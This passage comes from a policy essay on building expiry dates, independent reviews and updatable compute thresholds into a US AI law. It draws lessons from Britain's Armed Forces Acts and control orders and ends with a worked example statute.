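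Congress also cannot bind itself firmly, because each chamber can change its own procedures. In 2008, the House suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia that President George W. Bush had sent it. But House leaders had to hold a public vote to do that, which is harder than quietly leaving a bill in committee.

The 2011 budget law also provided fast-track treatment for whatever its special deficit committee recommended. The committee agreed on nothing, so there was no bill to speed up. A clean renewal avoids that problem because its text is little more than a new date.

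### Splitting and moving the date

Legislators can give the parts of a law separate expiry dates, so that one failed renewal does not end the whole law. Suppose a law has five parts and any renewal vote in Congress has a 90 per cent chance of passing. A single vote on the whole law has a 90 per cent chance of keeping all five parts and a 10 per cent chance of losing them all. With five independent votes, the chance of keeping all five falls to 59 per cent, but the chance of losing all five falls to one in 100,000. On average, Congress keeps four and a half parts either way.

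Giving each part of a law its own expiry date works badly when the parts depend on each other. If audits require a licensing office and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of renewal, both survive only 81 per cent of the time. Every extra date also gives a faction another renewal to hold up. It makes sense to keep parts on the same date if one cannot work without the other, or if each gives a different side a reason to renew, as preemption and safety duties do. Other parts can have their own dates.

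Drafters can also choose a better expiry date than the chemical programme and the 2015 cyber law had. A date in the spring of an odd-numbered year would avoid the recess, the end of the fiscal year and the election campaign.

Legislatures often save a renewal by attaching it to a must-pass bill, as Congress has done by extending the 2015 cyber law in government funding measures. Setting the expiry date for a time when no such bill is due could therefore make a lapse more likely, unless the statute also guarantees a vote.

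### A report before the vote

The UK has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an outside lawyer who can see secret material and whose reports ministers must publish. The reviewer's work can be combined with an expiry date, as it was for the control orders of 2005. These orders let ministers impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects whom they could not prosecute. The power expired each year unless both Houses of Parliament agreed to continue it, and the home secretary had to consult the reviewer before asking them.

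Most members of Parliament could not see the evidence against the suspects, so they relied on the judgment of a reviewer who had seen it. Lord Carlile, the reviewer for most of that period, thought the orders were still necessary in a small number of cases. Parliament renewed the power every year until 2011, when a new government replaced it with a milder system with a five-year term.

The annual reports made debate better informed, but the courts and a change of government did more to change the policy. A reviewer can also grow too close to the officials who supply the information. For AI, the reviewer would need access to incident reports, audit findings and perhaps the models themselves, and would need to report early enough for legislators to use the results.

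### Britain's Armed Forces Acts

British military law has depended on regular renewal for more than three centuries. The Bill of Rights of 1688 forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament once gave that consent in yearly acts, according to the official notes on the *Armed Forces Act 2001*. It now passes a full act every five years. In the years between, both Houses approve an order that continues the law for up to one more year. No such order could extend the law past the five-year limit, according to the official notes on *Section 1* of the 2011 act.

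Soldiers have no employment contract, and if the Armed Forces Act lapsed, the government could not maintain the system of military command, discipline and justice, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26* (Mills, 2026).

The annual order is a light check. Members usually debate it in a small committee, and a minister told the Commons in 2025 that support for service personnel was strong on all sides, according to Westminster Brief. The five-yearly bill gets more attention. A special Commons committee can take evidence, make visits, examine the bill line by line and amend it. The 2006, 2011 and 2021 committees also published reports, but the 2016 committee did not.

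These renewals have led to policy changes. In 2021 Conservative ministers resisted calls to make national government departments consider the needs of service families and veterans when making policy. The Labour government included that duty in the 2026 bill, along with a new defence housing body and measures against drones near military sites. Opponents of the government also use the bill. In October 2026 the House of Lords voted 259 to 173 against the government to add a standard for military homes, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*. The existing law was due to expire ten weeks later.

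#### Does government control explain the record?

A British government normally has a majority in the Commons and decides most of its timetable. In January 2026 the Commons agreed without a vote to let work on the renewal bill carry over into the next session (TheyWorkForYou, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026). No British committee chair can keep a renewal from the floor for a year, as Rand Paul has done in the US Senate. Ministers could therefore finish the previous renewal on 15 December 2021 (Forces News, *Explained*), with about two weeks to spare and no sign of a crisis.

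Broad agreement also matters. *The UK's New Armed Forces Bill*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, described the 2021 bill's approval as "not in doubt" because it had cross-party support. The law also stayed in force between 2017 and 2019, when the government had no majority of its own and lost important votes on Brexit. If the annual orders passed in those years, government control cannot be the whole explanation.

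Fear of a lapse is also not enough by itself to ensure a smooth renewal. American politicians fear a default on the debt and still have standoffs that risk one. The British system probably works because nearly everyone wants the renewal and the people who might exploit it do not control the timetable. Supporters of an AI law in Congress could not count on either condition.

### Numbers that officials can update

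Some parts of an AI law go out of date much faster than others. Suppose the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability falls by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to build in 2027 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2030, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Even if Congress met its renewal deadline, it would correct the threshold only after three years. A regulator could correct it every year while the core duties stayed permanent.

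The Cato Institute says that under the June 2026 draft, CAISI could only suggest new definitions to Congress. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise but not lower the threshold would not help either.

A yearly update also removes much of the reason for an expiry date. Broughel, who favours expiry dates for regulations, accepts that some rules can do without them. He cites a regulation in which the US health department set expiry dates for most of its rules but exempted some that it already reviewed every year. The department later withdrew the regulation.

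An unelected official who can change the threshold could bring more companies under the law or exempt a favoured one. Congress can limit this power by fixing a range. A range that let the regulator lower the threshold to a hundredth of its original level would cover about four years of progress at the assumed rate, after which Congress would have to act.

### Who gains from a lapse

Expiry dates in security law come largely from distrust of government power. If a surveillance power lapses, the agencies lose it and the people they were watching benefit. It therefore falls to the agencies to win a renewal, and they are well able to do so because they notice a lapse at once and have lawyers, evidence and access to legislators.

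When a duty on companies lapses, the companies gain at the expense of members of the public, who may never hear about it. Usually nobody has the job of asking for the duty back. The chemical industry was unusual in asking Congress to keep rules that bound its own members.

| What expires | Who gains from a lapse | Who has to seek renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Power to search stored messages | People whose messages the agencies hold | Intelligence agencies |
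| Power to suspend an AI model | Developers | The Commerce Department |
| Duty to report incidents | Developers | Safety groups and the public |
| Preemption | States that want their own rules | Developers |

The same three-year expiry clause can therefore restrain a powerful party in one section of a law and benefit one in another. Preemption belongs with the surveillance powers, even though it regulates nobody directly, because the developers who would lose it can easily lobby to restore it.

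The distinction is imperfect, because an audit duty also lets the state demand a company's records, and a libertarian could fairly call that a power over the people who run the company. This objection is weaker for firms with revenue above $500 million, which can defend themselves in Congress.

### A worked AI statute

Suppose the president signs an AI law on 1 March 2027 with the following time rules.

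| Part | Time rule | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Permanent, with an outside review every four years | The institute continues |
| Incident reporting | Permanent | The duty continues |
| Audits | Expire on 31 March 2031, with a three-month transition | Audits end on 30 June 2031 |
| Technical thresholds | The regulator reviews them every year, within a range | The latest figures stay in force |
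| Preemption | The same dates as audits | States regain their authority on 30 June 2031 |

An independent reviewer with access to audit findings and incident reports would deliver a review by 30 November 2030, just after the midterm elections. The new Congress would then be guaranteed a vote before the end of March on a single bill renewing both audits and preemption for four years.

#### The safety institute

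The institute should be permanent because the audits, incident reports and threshold updates would depend on it, and because its tests and secure facilities take years to produce benefits.

The strongest objection to a permanent agency is that it can drift towards the interests of the companies it oversees. Cato already worries about this kind of capture in the licensing of auditors. If it happened, Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to reform the agency over a president's veto. An outside review and an annual budget are weaker tools than the threat of closure, but they are probably still the better choice, because short terms make hiring harder and American states have rarely used expiry to close important agencies.

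#### Incident reporting

Incident reports cost less than audits, and officials need an unbroken series of them to notice a pattern. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A permanent reporting duty could keep those terms.

The danger here is that the definition of an incident will become outdated. Officials in 2032 might receive many reports about problems that no longer matter and none about a kind of failure that nobody foresaw in 2027. The regulator should be able to update the definition along with the thresholds, though this lets an official decide more of what the law says.

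#### Audits

Nobody knows yet whether licensed auditors can judge catastrophic risk, so audits are the part that most needs a deliberate decision. The longer term would give the reviewer up to six rounds of audits to study, whereas the June draft allowed four in total. The guaranteed vote would keep a committee chair or a few senators from ending audits by delaying renewal.

Giving the audit duty an expiry date is the least certain choice in the statute. The duty binds companies, and few voters would notice if it disappeared, which is a good argument for making it permanent. The case for expiry depends on the link with preemption, because large developers would have to accept audits again to keep a national standard. If developers came to care less about state laws, they would lose that reason to accept audits, and the audits would probably lapse.

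#### Technical thresholds

The regulator could raise the computing threshold freely or lower it to as little as a hundredth of its starting level, and would have to publish its reasons each year. If the regulator missed a review, the existing threshold would stay in force and no duty would lapse. Only Congress could change the revenue threshold, which would protect small companies if the regulator lowered the computing threshold too far.

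Critics could reply that deciding whom a law covers is its central political choice, and that elected members should make it. The range only partly addresses this objection, since a hundredfold change could extend the law to many models that Congress never discussed. Congress could overturn a new figure, but a president who supported the regulator could veto the attempt.

#### Preemption

Preemption should expire because the companies that want it can organize to keep it. The three-month transition would give companies time to prepare for the state rules that would come back into force.

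The strongest objection is that a later Congress could renew preemption alone, perhaps in a defence or funding bill, and let the audits expire. The statute can make this harder by giving the guaranteed vote only to the joint renewal. Then 41 senators who wanted the audits could block a separate renewal of preemption, if they were willing to hold up any bill it was attached to.
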